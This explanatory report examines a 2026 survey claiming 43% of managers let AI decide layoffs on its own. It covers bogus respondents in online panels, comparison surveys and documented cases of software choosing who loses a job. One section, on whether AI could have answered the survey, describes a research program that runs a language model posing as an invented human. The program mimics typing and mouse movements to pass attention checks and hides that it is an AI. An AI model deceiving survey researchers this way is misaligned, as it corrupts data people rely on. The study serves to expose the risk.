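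By that definition, 4% to 6% of respondents in the opt-in panels were bogus, as were 7% on the crowdsourcing site and 1% in each address-based panel. The bogus respondents tended to give positive answers, even when these made little sense together. For example, 78% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president and 84% approved of Obamacare. Some answered "Great product" to questions that had nothing to do with products. Removing the bogus respondents lowered the share of people who thought the country was heading in the right direction by 2 percentage points in the opt-in panels and 4 on the crowdsourcing site.

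Those errors are small, but errors can be much larger for rare views and for some groups. Pew Research Center (2024) describes an experiment in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share is practically zero. Pew also re-examined an opt-in poll from December 2023, in which 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. A month later, Pew asked its randomly recruited panel an identically worded question, and only 3% agreed.

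*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a later Pew test with 11,114 opt-in respondents. Pew asked four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no, such as whether the person had visited the International Space Station (10% said yes) or used a social media site that Pew had made up (6%). Eighteen percent said yes to at least one. This test differed from the one in 2020, so the higher figure doesn't show how much the problem has grown.

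### Which findings apply to managers

The submarine and Holocaust results are the least relevant to the layoff survey. They concern people who said they were under 30, and only those who gave an age between 25 and 29 could have qualified as managers. They also concern very rare things, where a few false answers can multiply the result. A few false answers can't multiply a figure of 43%, but they could multiply the survey's smaller results, such as the 8% of managers who have AI weigh age.

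Some respondents over 30 are unreliable too. Mercer also measured how much people favoured whichever answer appeared first, a sign that they weren't reading properly. Averaged over 13 questions, putting an answer first raised its share by 11 points among people under 30, 10 points among those aged 30 to 49, and only 4 points among those aged 50 to 64. Many managers are in their thirties and forties. College graduates also failed the trap questions more often than people with some college education, by 11 points.

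These are the ages and qualifications that people *claimed*. Mercer warns against concluding that young or Hispanic people are poor survey-takers, because insincere respondents often claim to belong to those groups, perhaps to qualify for more surveys. People might falsely claim a management job at a large company for the same reason, though Pew didn't test that.

Neither study gives a rate for Pollfish. Mercer's respondents came from another marketplace, and Kennedy and colleagues withheld the names of the companies they tested.

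### How screening can make the problem worse

Even if bogus respondents are a small part of the pool, they can be a large part of a survey that admits only a rare group. Suppose 1,000 people open a survey, and 70 of them (7%) are bogus and all claim to qualify. Of the 930 honest people, 5%, or about 47, qualify. The survey then admits 117 people, and about 60% of them are bogus.

These numbers are invented, and the result changes a lot with the assumptions. If 20% of the honest respondents qualified, the bogus share would be 27%. If 5% of the honest respondents and only half of the bogus ones qualified, it would be 43%.

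The share of bogus respondents also depends on whether they lie strategically or click at random. Someone who clicks at random, with an even chance of passing each of five screening questions, passes all five only about 3% of the time. In the example, that would bring the bogus share below 5%. The layoff survey had a long list of conditions, so it probably screened out most careless clickers. People who could guess the qualifying answers are the bigger concern, since anyone asked about direct reports can easily guess that they need some to qualify.

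If a platform already knows its members' age, education and job, it can invite only those who match a survey's conditions. Members never see the conditions, so it's harder for them to guess which answers would qualify them. Pollfish offers this kind of targeting, so ResumeTemplates.com may have applied some of its conditions this way. Anyone who lied when they signed up would still get in, though. And Pollfish is unlikely to have known in advance who uses AI to make decisions about their staff, so the survey probably had to include a question about it.

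Pollfish also removes suspicious responses. Prodege says Pollfish uses machine learning to detect bots, duplicate respondents, people who rush and people who keep choosing the same option, and adds questions to check that respondents are paying attention. Simple versions of these checks miss most bogus respondents. In the 2020 Pew study, 84% of bogus respondents passed a question that told them which answer to choose, and 87% passed a speed check.

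Better checks help. Before any screening, 7% of Mercer's respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, which hardly any honest person would do. Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut that to 1%. That drop is partly circular, since the trap questions catch people who say yes, but the average advantage of appearing first also fell, from 7 points to 3. A commercial prescreening service did almost as well, though it would have rejected nearly half of the respondents. Matching people to voter records made the data worse, because many honest people refused to give their names and addresses.

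### What bogus answers could do to the 43%

The effect depends on how many respondents were bogus and how they answered. If *b* is the bogus share of the sample and *y* is the share of bogus respondents who said yes, the share of genuine managers who said yes is (0.43 − *by*) / (1 − *b*). The table gives this share for bogus shares of 7% (the top of the range in Pew's 2020 study), 18% (the share caught by the trap questions) and 40% (a survey whose screening had failed badly).

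| Bogus share of sample | Genuine figure if all bogus respondents said yes | If half did | If none did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 39% | 42% | 46% |
| 18% | 30% | 41% | 52% |
| 40% | 5% | 38% | 72% |

Pew's findings suggest that bogus respondents would tend to say yes, so the 43% is more likely to be too high than too low. But at most 13% of the sample can have said yes to everything, because only 13% said they had replaced a worker's job with AI. If managers chose the factors AI weighs from a list, anyone who ticked every box would also have ticked age, and only about 8% of the sample did. So the 5% in the bottom row is very unlikely, at least if bogus respondents agree with everything.

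That doesn't rule out more selective respondents. Someone who realized the survey was meant for managers who use AI might have said yes to the main questions and then ticked one or two boxes at the top of each list.

### How Pollfish compares with other platforms

The best direct evidence on Pollfish is fairly favourable. Esch, Mylonopoulos and Theoharakis (2025), in *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, gave the same questionnaire to about 400 US respondents each from Pollfish, MTurk (Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks), Prolific (which recruits people for research studies) and a panel run by the survey company Qualtrics.

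In the first round, in 2021, Pollfish respondents passed more attention checks than those from Prolific or Qualtrics and about as many as those from MTurk. The researchers also recruited people through an outside channel that didn't apply Pollfish's filters, and that group did worst, so the filtering seems to work. But Pollfish doesn't show customers the responses it removes, so they can't tell whether it removes some kinds of people more than others.

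The second round, in February 2024, added a less familiar test called an infrequency scale. It consists of statements that nearly all attentive people answer the same way, so a high score suggests that someone isn't reading. The failure rate was 3% on Prolific, 9% on Qualtrics, 14% on Pollfish and 95% on MTurk. Most of the Pollfish respondents who failed had passed at least two of the three ordinary attention checks, so a survey that relied on those checks would have kept them.

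About 74% of the people who started the 2024 questionnaire on Pollfish didn't finish it, compared with 2% on Prolific. A dropout rate that high could skew the results if the people who quit differed from those who finished, for example if busy managers were more likely to quit.

These results suggest that Pollfish respondents are more attentive than the platform's critics might expect, though less attentive than Prolific's. The results are much weaker evidence about whether people who say they're managers really are, because Esch and colleagues accepted anyone living in the US, which gave respondents no reason to invent a job.

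### Managers who hide what they do

Real managers may also give false answers. Letting a chatbot choose who loses a job looks bad, so a manager who has done it may answer "never". The 43% would then be too low, and the 91% who say they would override a recommendation they disagreed with would be too high.

Pollfish respondents may be especially inclined to present themselves in a flattering light. In the 2024 round, they scored highest on a scale that measures this, averaging 3.6 against 2.3 on Prolific. The scale wasn't about AI or management, so it shows only a general tendency.

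It's also unclear whether managers would be more tempted to overstate or understate their use of AI. Nearly half said their company encourages AI use, and some may have exaggerated how much they use it to seem up to date. An anonymous form probably reduces both temptations compared with an interview, but nobody checked the answers against company records.

### Could AI have answered the survey?

AI could have completed some of the survey responses. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that uses a large language model to complete surveys without human help. It answers as an invented person with a given age, education, income and home state, and keeps a record of its earlier answers so that later ones fit. It also imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors.

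Westwood ran the program 300 times on 20 attention checks taken from the research literature. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never answered that it had done something impossible, such as visiting the moon, so trap questions like Pew's would probably not detect it. On a question where humans were supposed to type 17 and AI models the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. It usually declined tasks that would have revealed it was an AI, such as reciting the Constitution.

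The model was OpenAI's o4-mini, which is far weaker than the models available when the layoff survey ran in July 2026. A program like this could easily pose as a 42-year-old manager with a degree and six direct reports.

This result shows what AI can do on a survey but not how often it does so. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing a survey from a link is much easier than staying on a well-run panel undetected. To stay on, a program would need an account with a believable history and would have to get past checks on its device and on patterns across many surveys. Rothschild and colleagues also object that Westwood withheld the code, so other researchers can't reproduce the result.

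One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so the group has some interest in defending paid panels. PNAS, which published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. The reply's main point still seems logically sound to me, since passing a test in isolation doesn't get a program onto a panel.

Evidence from real surveys is mixed. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses collected by 12 companies contained text that a human probably hadn't written. At a 13th company, about 16% of 400 responses did. Prolific funded the study and created the detection tool. If rates vary this much between companies, an average is weak evidence about the rate at Pollfish.

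Some participants also use AI to help with their own answers. In a pilot study described in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. The published results of the layoff survey all look like answers to multiple-choice questions, which give people little reason to ask a chatbot for help.

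Westwood thinks surveys that let anyone enrol are most at risk from fully automated answers, while those that recruit people from randomly chosen addresses are probably immune. Pollfish's network of apps and websites seems closer to open enrolment. Its reward communities, where members keep an account over time, might be easier to police. ResumeTemplates.com didn't say how many of its respondents came from the network and how many from the communities.

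### What the sponsor gains

A survey about layoffs can publicize ResumeTemplates.com to people worried about their jobs, and striking results are more likely to get press coverage. This gives the company a reason to choose dramatic questions and headlines, but it isn't evidence that the company changed any answers.

The presentation leans towards the dramatic. The title, *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026), leaves out the "help" in "help decide" and the fact that everyone surveyed already used AI to manage staff. The opening paragraph describes them only as using AI at work. The full condition appears in the note on methods at the end, where a journalist could easily miss it. But the company also published the less alarming results, including the 57% who never let AI decide alone.

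Career sites often run surveys like this, which can be quick and cheap. Resume Genius' *2026 AI Layoffs Report* (2026) used Pollfish to survey 1,000 people who had lost jobs, and collected all the responses on 29 July 2026. Esch and colleagues paid Pollfish $4.40 per response in 2024. At that price, 1,000 responses would cost $4,400, although a narrow group like managers who use AI may well cost more.

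The coverage can be worth far more than that. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) brought national attention to Resume Builder's earlier survey. ResumeBuilder.com's *Privacy Policy* (2026) names its operator as BOLD LLC, which also runs the career sites MyPerfectResume and LiveCareer. In March 2026, MyPerfectResume commissioned its own Pollfish survey, published as *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, which lists a BOLD email address for press inquiries. The report called its sample of 1,000 HR employees "nationally representative", which is a strong claim for people recruited through reward schemes.

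Whether BOLD also owns ResumeTemplates.com is unconfirmed. That site's survey closely resembles Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*, with the same platform, similar conditions for taking part and many of the same questions. The two companies may share an owner, or one may have copied a format that had worked for the other. Either way, similar results from the two surveys would only weakly confirm each other, because any error caused by the platform or the screening would probably appear in both.

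## What do other surveys show?

No other survey confirms that 43% of managers who use AI on their staff have let it decide a layoff on its own. Two earlier surveys by career sites also suggest that AI is common in layoffs, but both used Pollfish, so they may share its errors. Pollsters with better samples asked about other things, such as software for managing staff in general or jobs lost to AI.

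Westfall reported the earliest survey compared here for Capterra, a site that reviews business software. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) describes a telephone survey of managers for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Resume Builder surveyed managers, and MyPerfectResume surveyed HR staff. For the workers' side, James and Pendell reported Gallup's findings on people who had lost their jobs, and Resume Genius ran its own survey.

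| Sponsor and date | Sample | Subject of the question | Result | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capterra, November 2022, in Westfall | 300 US HR leaders | Relying on software and algorithms to cut labour costs in a future recession | 98% would, at least somewhat | Everyone surveyed |
| OECD, June to August 2024, in Milanez and colleagues | 6,047 managers in six countries | Whether the firm has any of 15 tools to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff | 90% in the US | US managers surveyed |
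| Resume Builder, June 2025 | 1,342 US managers | Using AI to determine layoffs | 66% do | About 820 who use AI to manage staff |
| The same survey | The same managers | Letting AI make staff decisions without human input | 45% do, at least sometimes | The same 820 |
| MyPerfectResume, March 2026 | 1,000 US HR employees | Whether AI is used fairly in layoffs | 26% don't use it for them | Everyone surveyed |
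| ResumeTemplates.com, July 2026, in *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* | 1,000 US managers who use AI to manage staff | Letting AI make a layoff decision with no human review | 43% have | Everyone surveyed (probably) |
| Gallup, early 2026, in James and Pendell | US adults out of work because of a layoff | The main reason for the layoff, in their own words | 1% named AI or automation | Everyone in that group |
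| Resume Genius, July 2026 | 1,000 US workers laid off in the past two years | Whether AI or automation played a role | 53% believe it did | Everyone surveyed |

### Capterra's 98%

The HR leaders in Capterra's 2022 survey were predicting what they would do if a recession came in 2023, and none came. They said their departments would rely at least somewhat on HR software and algorithms when recommending ways to reduce labour costs. Those ways could include trimming the training budget, and looking up three years of payroll figures would count as relying on software. Capterra's figure therefore doesn't show that nearly every HR department was using AI for layoffs in 2022.

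The HR leaders' other answers were more cautious. Only 35% expected to rely mostly or solely on data, while 20% expected to rely mostly or solely on gut instinct. Just 7% planned to rely on data alone, which doesn't necessarily mean using AI. Of the 98%, only 47% were completely comfortable basing layoff decisions on the software's recommendations.

Few respondents to Capterra's survey were probably thinking of chatbots, because Capterra ran it in November 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month. But the criteria were already familiar. When asked what employee data they would use to make layoff decisions, 71% named skills and 70% named performance.

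### Resume Builder's 2025 survey

Resume Builder's survey is the closest match to the one from July 2026. Unlike the later survey, it included managers whether or not they used AI, so readers can work out what share of all its respondents gave each answer.

About 61% of the 1,342 managers used AI in decisions about their direct reports. Of those, 66% used it to determine layoffs and 64% terminations, or about 40% and 39% of everyone surveyed. More of the managers who used AI used it for raises (78%) and promotions (77%).

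Among managers who used AI to manage their staff, the most common uses were creating training materials (97%) and assessing performance (91%). An AI assessment can still affect a layoff months later. If a chatbot writes someone's review in March and the company uses reviews to rank staff for layoffs in October, AI has helped choose who leaves, even if nobody uses it then. Managers in that position might truthfully say they don't use AI for layoffs.

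Axios noted that the data don't show how managers were using the tools. One manager might have asked AI to organise material for performance reviews, and another might have asked ChatGPT whom to lay off next.

Resume Builder also asked managers who used AI to manage staff how often they let it make decisions without human input. Five percent said all the time, 16% said often and 24% said sometimes. Together they make up 45% of this group, or about 27% of everyone surveyed. The question covered any decision about staff, from choosing a training course to choosing whom to lay off, and the survey has no separate figure for layoffs.

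Some of the coverage missed these distinctions. The headline of Srivastava's article on the HR news site People Matters, *60% of HR consult ChatGPT for layoff decisions*, has three mistakes. The respondents were managers rather than HR staff, the 60% used AI for some decision about their staff but not necessarily layoffs, and only about half of the managers who used AI relied mainly on ChatGPT.

### Has use risen since 2025?

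The two surveys show no increase. All the figures below are shares of managers who already used AI in decisions about their staff.

| Answer | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI for layoffs | 66% | 59% |
| Use AI for firings | 64% | 58% |
| Let AI decide alone, at least sometimes | 45% (any staff decision) | 43% (layoffs) |
| Let AI decide alone often or all the time | 21% (any staff decision) | 17% (layoffs) |
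| Believe AI can be fair and unbiased | 71% (staff decisions) | 63% (layoffs) |
| Were asked to assess whether AI could replace a role | 46% | 44% |
| Had no training or guidance | 24% | 38% |

The fall from 45% to 43% is almost no evidence of a change. Even with random samples of this size, two identical surveys could differ by four points by chance. The questions also differed, and the 2025 one should have drawn more yes answers because it covered every kind of staff decision. If managers are more careful with layoffs than with training plans, the share for layoffs alone could even have risen.

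The fall from 66% to 59% is harder to dismiss, since both figures concern layoffs. Company size may explain it, because only the 2025 survey included small and mid-sized companies. In a company of 30 people, one manager with a chatbot may decide the whole layoff without the HR staff and lawyers who would share the decision in a company of 5,000.

The use of AI for layoffs may also have grown even though the percentage fell, because more managers may now use AI on their staff. In 2025, 66% of the managers who used AI on their staff used it for layoffs, which was 40% of all managers surveyed. At the 2026 rate of 59%, 68% of all managers would have to use AI on their staff to produce the same 40%. If more than 68% do, a larger share of managers now uses AI for layoffs than in 2025. This is plausible because the first people to adopt a tool are often the keenest, and later users may be more cautious.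 ResumeTemplates.com surveyed only managers who already used AI on their staff, so its results can't show whether that group has grown.

The figures on replacing workers are even harder to compare. Resume Builder said in a heading that 1 in 4 managers had replaced direct reports with AI. In the text, it said that 46% of the managers who used AI on their staff had to assess whether it could replace a position, that 57% of those decided it could, and that 43% went ahead. This means that 20% of the managers using AI on their staff replaced someone if the 43% is a share of everyone who had to make the assessment, or 11% if it is a share of those who decided that AI could do the job. The heading probably describes only the managers who had to make the assessment, since 43% of 57% is about 25%. The 13% in 2026 is therefore either a clear fall from 20% or a slight rise from 11%.

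### HR departments and other employers

In response to a question about fairness in MyPerfectResume's survey, 51% of HR employees were confident that AI is used fairly in layoffs, 23% had doubts, and 26% said they don't use AI in layoff decisions. This doesn't establish that the other 74% use it, which would be a much higher figure, because people could have confidence in the practice or doubts about it without working for a company that does it.

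The 74% figure for layoff decisions is hard to believe because only 52% of managers in the same survey said they use AI for workforce planning, which includes restructuring and evaluating roles. If both figures were right, at least 22% would use AI in layoff decisions but not in the planning that usually comes first. A figure nearer to 50% would fit the rest of the survey better, though MyPerfectResume didn't publish one.

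An earlier survey found much less use of AI in HR. *We Need Better Data on Workplace AI* (Davis, 2024) cites a 2024 survey of HR professionals in which 26% used any form of AI, mostly for recruitment and hiring. Of those users, 10% (under 3% of everyone surveyed) said their firms used AI to monitor staff. In MyPerfectResume's 2026 survey, 73% of respondents said they use AI in hiring decisions. Growth in AI use probably explains some of the gap, but some may come from differences in who was surveyed, so the two figures don't give a rate of growth.

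Employers outside the US also report lower figures than the career sites. HireRight, a background-check company, commissioned the pollster YouGov to survey employers in several markets. Khaleej Times' *UAE firms use AI to decide promotions and layoffs, says new report* (2026) gives the results for the United Arab Emirates, where 31% of employers use AI to assist with termination decisions and 42% use it to support promotion decisions, the highest share for promotions in any market surveyed. Resume Builder's figure for promotions works out at 47% of all its managers, but it counts individual managers rather than employers. The newspaper's headline refers to layoffs, but "termination" can also cover firings.

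The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* reports on a poll of small and mid-sized EU firms by Eurobarometer, the EU's regular survey series. The poll found that 42% of firms used AI or algorithmic management, but the firms described only 2% of decisions as fully automated. 49% didn't trust such systems with decisions about staff.

The 2% is a share of decisions and the 43% is a share of managers, so both can be correct. Suppose 100 managers each make 50 decisions, and 43 of the managers leave a single decision to AI. Then 43% of the managers have let AI decide alone, but AI has made less than 1% of the decisions.

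### What the OECD measured

The OECD's survey has the strongest sample of managers. Interviewers telephoned mid-level managers at firms with 20 or more employees in the US, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Japan. The managers did not have to join a rewards scheme to take part. Milanez and colleagues drew the sample by firm size and industry, then weighted the answers to represent each country's firms.

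According to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of US firms had at least one of the 15 tools on its list, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries surveyed and 40% in Japan. The list includes software that allocates work schedules, tracks workers' location or keeps a performance leaderboard, so a restaurant chain that used software only to schedule shifts would count.

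Two of the 15 tools are closer to layoff decisions because firms use them to reward good performance or sanction poor performance. Across all six countries, 23% of firms had a tool for rewarding workers and 14% had one for sanctioning them. The OECD suggests that firms are generally slower to adopt tools with serious consequences for workers, though it calls the US an exception.

*The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) reports that 67% of US firms have sanction tools, compared with 4% in Europe. The 14% figure is about the simple average of 67% for the US, 4% for each of the four European countries and almost nothing for Japan, so it doesn't describe any of these countries well. The OECD found sanction tools less common than reward tools in every country, so more than 67% of US firms must have a reward tool.

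The OECD's finding that two-thirds of US firms have software to sanction workers doesn't measure the use of AI in layoffs. None of the 15 tools in the survey is for layoffs or dismissals, and a sanction could be a written warning or a smaller bonus. The OECD also counted software that contains no AI. Phonandroid's *Votre logiciel de travail vous surveille peut-être*, a French article on the survey, lists SAP, Workday, Jira, Asana and Trello among the products managers named. Jira and Trello are mainly for tracking tasks. The adoption figures cover which tools a firm provides, so they don't show whether a program flags a slow worker to a supervisor or imposes the penalty itself.

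The OECD's *AI and work* reports that 76% of US managers work at firms that provide ten or more of the tools, while European firms most often provide three to five. Very few US managers reported fewer than eight, so US firms seem to have either none of the tools or most of them. Many may have bought large HR packages that include most of these functions. US managers may also have been more inclined to say yes to each item the interviewer listed, which would inflate the 67% and the other US figures.

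Law is another possible reason for the gap with Europe. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, says that 55% of US firms monitor workers' conversations and communications, compared with 6% in Europe. Phonandroid says the OECD attributes the difference to European rules that give workers more protection.

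Survey results also depend heavily on how researchers define algorithmic management. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) compares several recent European surveys. One found that 14.5% of firms use algorithmic management, while another found that it affects 42.3% of workers. Some of that difference arises because large firms employ many workers. EPRS also points to differences in wording, and attributes the OECD's higher figures to a broader definition.

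Surveys that ask about AI in staff evaluation tend to have commercial sponsors. The Contrarian's *Your Boss Is a Piece of Software* cites a 2025 survey of 1,500 US employers by ExpressVPN, which sells online privacy software. In that survey, 61% said they use AI to measure productivity. This is closer to layoff decisions than the OECD's list, but employers can measure productivity with AI without using it to choose whom to lay off.

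Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) reports on a newer OECD survey, which found that fewer than 10% of nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries use generative AI for work every day. This doesn't contradict the career sites' findings, because the OECD sample covers adults in general, and a manager who consults a chatbot only for an occasional layoff decision isn't a daily user.

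### What laid-off workers say

The August headlines about laid-off workers came from a Resume Genius survey, in which 53% said they believed AI or automation had played a role in their layoff. That figure includes 22% who said their employer had told them directly that automation had replaced their role, and 31% who suspected AI was involved but had no confirmation. Unconfirmed suspicion was most common among workers under 30, at 39%, compared with 25% among those aged 46 to 61.

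The survey concerns AI as a reason for layoffs, so it doesn't show how often AI chose the people.

By contrast, only 1% of the laid-off workers Gallup questioned named AI or automation as the main cause. Part of the gap arises because Gallup asked people to describe the primary reason in their own words, while Resume Genius counted any role for AI. Someone whose employer automated part of a department to save money might tell Gallup "cost-cutting" and tell Resume Genius that AI was involved. James and Pendell themselves warn that answers such as "restructuring" may hide AI's influence.

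The samples also differ. Gallup's figure covers only people who were still out of work, while Resume Genius used Pollfish to recruit anyone laid off in the previous two years. Gallup's sample is more trustworthy, but it may have included few laid-off workers, since only 6% of the unemployed adults it surveyed said they were out of work because of a layoff.

Two other surveys suggest that few workers have lost jobs to AI. A YouGov survey described in Fortune (2026) found that about 95% of employed US adults had not lost a job because of AI since 2023, although it left out anyone who had lost a job and not found another. Sostav's *ИИ пока не приводит к массовым увольнениям*, a Russian article on an OECD study, reports that 8% of workers knew of job cuts caused by AI at their company. In the same study, 11% of employers that had adopted AI had reduced their staff in the past year, compared with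 12% of those that hadn't.

Asking laid-off workers whether AI selected them probably wouldn't work well, because few could know. In the Resume Genius survey, 42% learned of their layoff from a group announcement, from a written message, or by losing access to their accounts or workplace. Employers most often cited company-wide cost cutting (37%), which doesn't tell people why they lost their job and a colleague didn't.

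### Why there is no official figure

The best source would be a large government survey of employers. The US Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey collects data from 300,000 businesses and has included questions about AI in some years. Davis, a labour economist, points out that those questions covered AI used to produce goods and services and excluded uses such as hiring and firing. Statistical agencies in the EU and Israel have asked businesses about AI in HR, so it is practical to ask.

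Among pollsters that use random samples, Gallup comes closest to measuring how managers use AI in layoffs. It regularly asks US managers how often they use AI, and it has asked laid-off workers why they lost their jobs, but neither question measures whether AI helped choose whom to lay off. Gallup could get much of the missing information by asking managers who have handled a layoff whether they used AI to make those choices, and whether anyone checked them.

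Two polls have asked the public about AI and firing, but neither measures what employers do. The Contrarian reports that in Pew's 2023 poll, 55% of Americans opposed letting a machine decide who is fired and 14% supported it. Kolmogorov Law's *The AI Layoff Defense* (2026) found that 87% of 500 US adults thought a human manager should have to review any layoff that AI recommends. Kolmogorov Law, a law firm, used Pollfish for the poll and published the result while California was debating such a requirement.

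## Where has software been used to choose who loses a job?

Employers acknowledged that software helped choose who lost their jobs in two well-documented layoffs, one at the payments company Xsolla in 2021 and one at the cosmetics company Estée Lauder in the UK. The other prominent cases involve firings, contract workers, or government software whose use in a layoff remains unconfirmed.

Some of this software isn't AI. A program that issues a warning after 30 minutes of inactivity follows a rule that someone wrote and anyone can check. AI finds patterns in data or, like a chatbot, generates an answer, so even its users may not know why it ranked one worker below another. Simple software can still lead to the wrong person losing a job. Human Resources Director's *A layoff selection score needs an explanation someone can review* (2026) tells HR departments to verify the data behind each score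 before they turn a spreadsheet ranking into a termination list.

| Case | Type of job loss | Software | How much it decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon warehouses, 2017–18 | Firing | Probably fixed rules | Everything at the last step, according to Amazon's lawyer; Amazon denies it |
| Amazon Flex drivers, reported 2021 | Loss of contract work | Algorithms, possibly AI | Nearly everything, according to former staff; Amazon denies it |
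| Xsolla, 2021 | Layoff | Analysis of activity data, possibly AI | It flagged people and the chief executive dismissed them |
| Estée Lauder, reported 2022 | Layoff | AI scoring of video interviews | 1% of the decision, according to the company |
| US government's AutoRIF, 2025 | Layoff | Fixed rules, with any added AI unconfirmed | It drafts lists for people to check |
| Krafton, ruling in 2026 | Firing | ChatGPT | It advised on how to remove someone, not whom to remove |

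### Amazon's warehouses

In September 2018, a lawyer for Amazon answered a dismissed worker's complaint in a letter to the federal National Labor Relations Board. The Verge obtained the letter and reported on it in 2019. According to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*, the lawyer described a system that tracked productivity and generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". In about a year, Amazon fired some 300 full-time workers, roughly 10% of the workforce, at its Baltimore warehouse for inefficiency.

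The system also measured "time off task", meaning gaps in a worker's package scanning. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* explains that managers asked workers about these gaps and could stop a warning if the answer satisfied them. After several warnings, the system fired the worker. On the lawyer's account, a manager could prevent a dismissal by stopping the warnings that led to it, but nobody had to approve the dismissal itself.

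Amazon said its own lawyer was wrong about this and that it was correcting the record with the board. It called the claim that an automatic system fires people "absolutely not true" and said managers can intervene. Even if they can, that doesn't show how often they did.

The warehouse system looks more like a set of rules than AI. Under guidelines that Motherboard obtained for a New York warehouse, a worker got a first written warning for 30 to 59 minutes of time off task. Managers also had to identify the worker with the most time off task in every shift and ask about each gap, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI.

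Amazon has said that less than 1% of its terminations in 2019 were for time off task or low productivity. If the 300 people fired in Baltimore were 10% of the workforce, about 3,000 people worked there, and the site would have had to terminate more than 30,000 people for those firings to be less than 1% of its terminations. The Baltimore figures therefore can't have been typical of 2019. Either Baltimore was unusual, Amazon changed its practice, or the two figures measure different things.

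### Amazon's delivery drivers

Flex drivers deliver Amazon packages in their own cars as independent contractors, so Amazon can remove them from its app without firing or laying off an employee. Bloomberg's *Fired by Bot at Amazon* (2021) drew on interviews with 15 drivers and with former Amazon managers. Amazon's software recorded whether drivers reached the delivery station and finished their routes on time, and whether they followed customers' instructions. It rated each driver Fantastic, Great, Fair or At Risk, and drivers whose ratings fell too far could lose access to the app.

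One driver, Neddra Lira, received an email on 1 October calling her standing "great". The next day she received another removing her for breaking the terms of service. She appealed and asked what she had done, but never got a specific answer. Another driver, Stephen Normandin, said his rating fell because of locked apartment complexes and a broken parcel locker.

Former managers told Bloomberg that Amazon expected mistakes but found it cheaper to trust the algorithms than to pay people to investigate, as long as drivers were easy to replace. When people did review a case, they usually rushed because they had their own performance targets. Amazon called the drivers' complaints anecdotal and said it investigates every appeal. It also told The Batch, an AI newsletter, that managers review the drivers its software flags and that an algorithm doesn't make the final decision.

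These accounts are compatible if managers approved removals without really examining them. Bloomberg's evidence suggests they did, although 15 drivers are a tiny and probably unrepresentative share of the people who have worked for Flex.

### Xsolla and Estée Lauder

Xsolla's chief executive, Aleksandr Agapitov, emailed about 150 people in Perm, Russia, to tell them they were losing their jobs. According to Game World Observer's translation (2021), he wrote that "my big data team" had analysed their activity in Gmail, chats, documents, dashboards and two work-tracking programs, Jira and Confluence. The team had tagged them as "unengaged and unproductive". The email leaked, and the company confirmed it was real.

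According to The Bell's *Top tech company uses AI to fire 30% of workforce*, the system picked 147 of about 500 employees to fire, and staff hadn't known it existed. The Bell calls it AI, but Agapitov mentions only data analysis in his email, and counting messages and edited documents wouldn't require AI.

Agapitov later explained in WN Hub's *Xsolla attributed the layoffs to a slowdown in growth* that the company cut staff because it had stopped growing by 40%. The activity data determined who lost their jobs, and calling those people unproductive made the layoff look like a mass firing for poor performance.

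A follow-up interview with Forbes Russia suggested that Xsolla might keep 60 of the people it had emailed, according to PocketGamer.biz. If it did, the company overruled the analysis in about 40% of cases. WN Hub reports that one programmer who was dismissed sued for reinstatement, back pay and a million rubles in damages.

In the Estée Lauder case, three make-up artists at MAC, one of the company's brands, had to reapply for their jobs during a round of redundancies. They took a video interview on software from HireVue, a recruiting platform. Personnel Today reports that the software assessed their answers and facial expressions, and compared the results with other data about their job performance. All three lost their jobs, though none had previously received a performance warning. They took legal action, and the company settled out of court. A BBC documentary made the case widely known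 in March 2022.

Estée Lauder said the automated assessment accounted for only 1% of its decision and that people did the rest, according to the law firm Irwin Mitchell's *Computer says no* (2022). A score with that weight could change the result only between candidates within about a point of each other on a 100-point scale. Because the case settled, no court tested the 1% figure. GCI Magazine reports that the company also denied failing to tell the women about the assessment.

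### Google's denial

In January 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, laid off about 12,000 people. The choices seemed random to many of those laid off, and one employee wondered in a chatroom whether a "mindless algorithm" had made them. Futurism reported that Google told The Washington Post there was "no algorithm involved".

The fact that layoffs look random is weak evidence that software chose who to cut. If executives choose people by salary or by which products they plan to drop, the result can look just as arbitrary to colleagues who don't know the criteria. Google's denial is unusually broad, because "algorithm" covers simple rules as well as AI, but nobody outside the company could check it. Marketplace noted the following month that many people were speculating about whether algorithms had been used in recent layoffs, and that no employer had disclosed using one.

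### Federal workers

The US Defense Department has a decades-old program for layoffs called AutoRIF, short for Automated Reduction in Force. In February 2025, WIRED reported that engineers from DOGE, the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, were modifying it. Federal law requires agencies to rank staff in a reduction in force by type of appointment, military service, length of service and performance ratings. A program can do much of this ranking by following rules, without AI.

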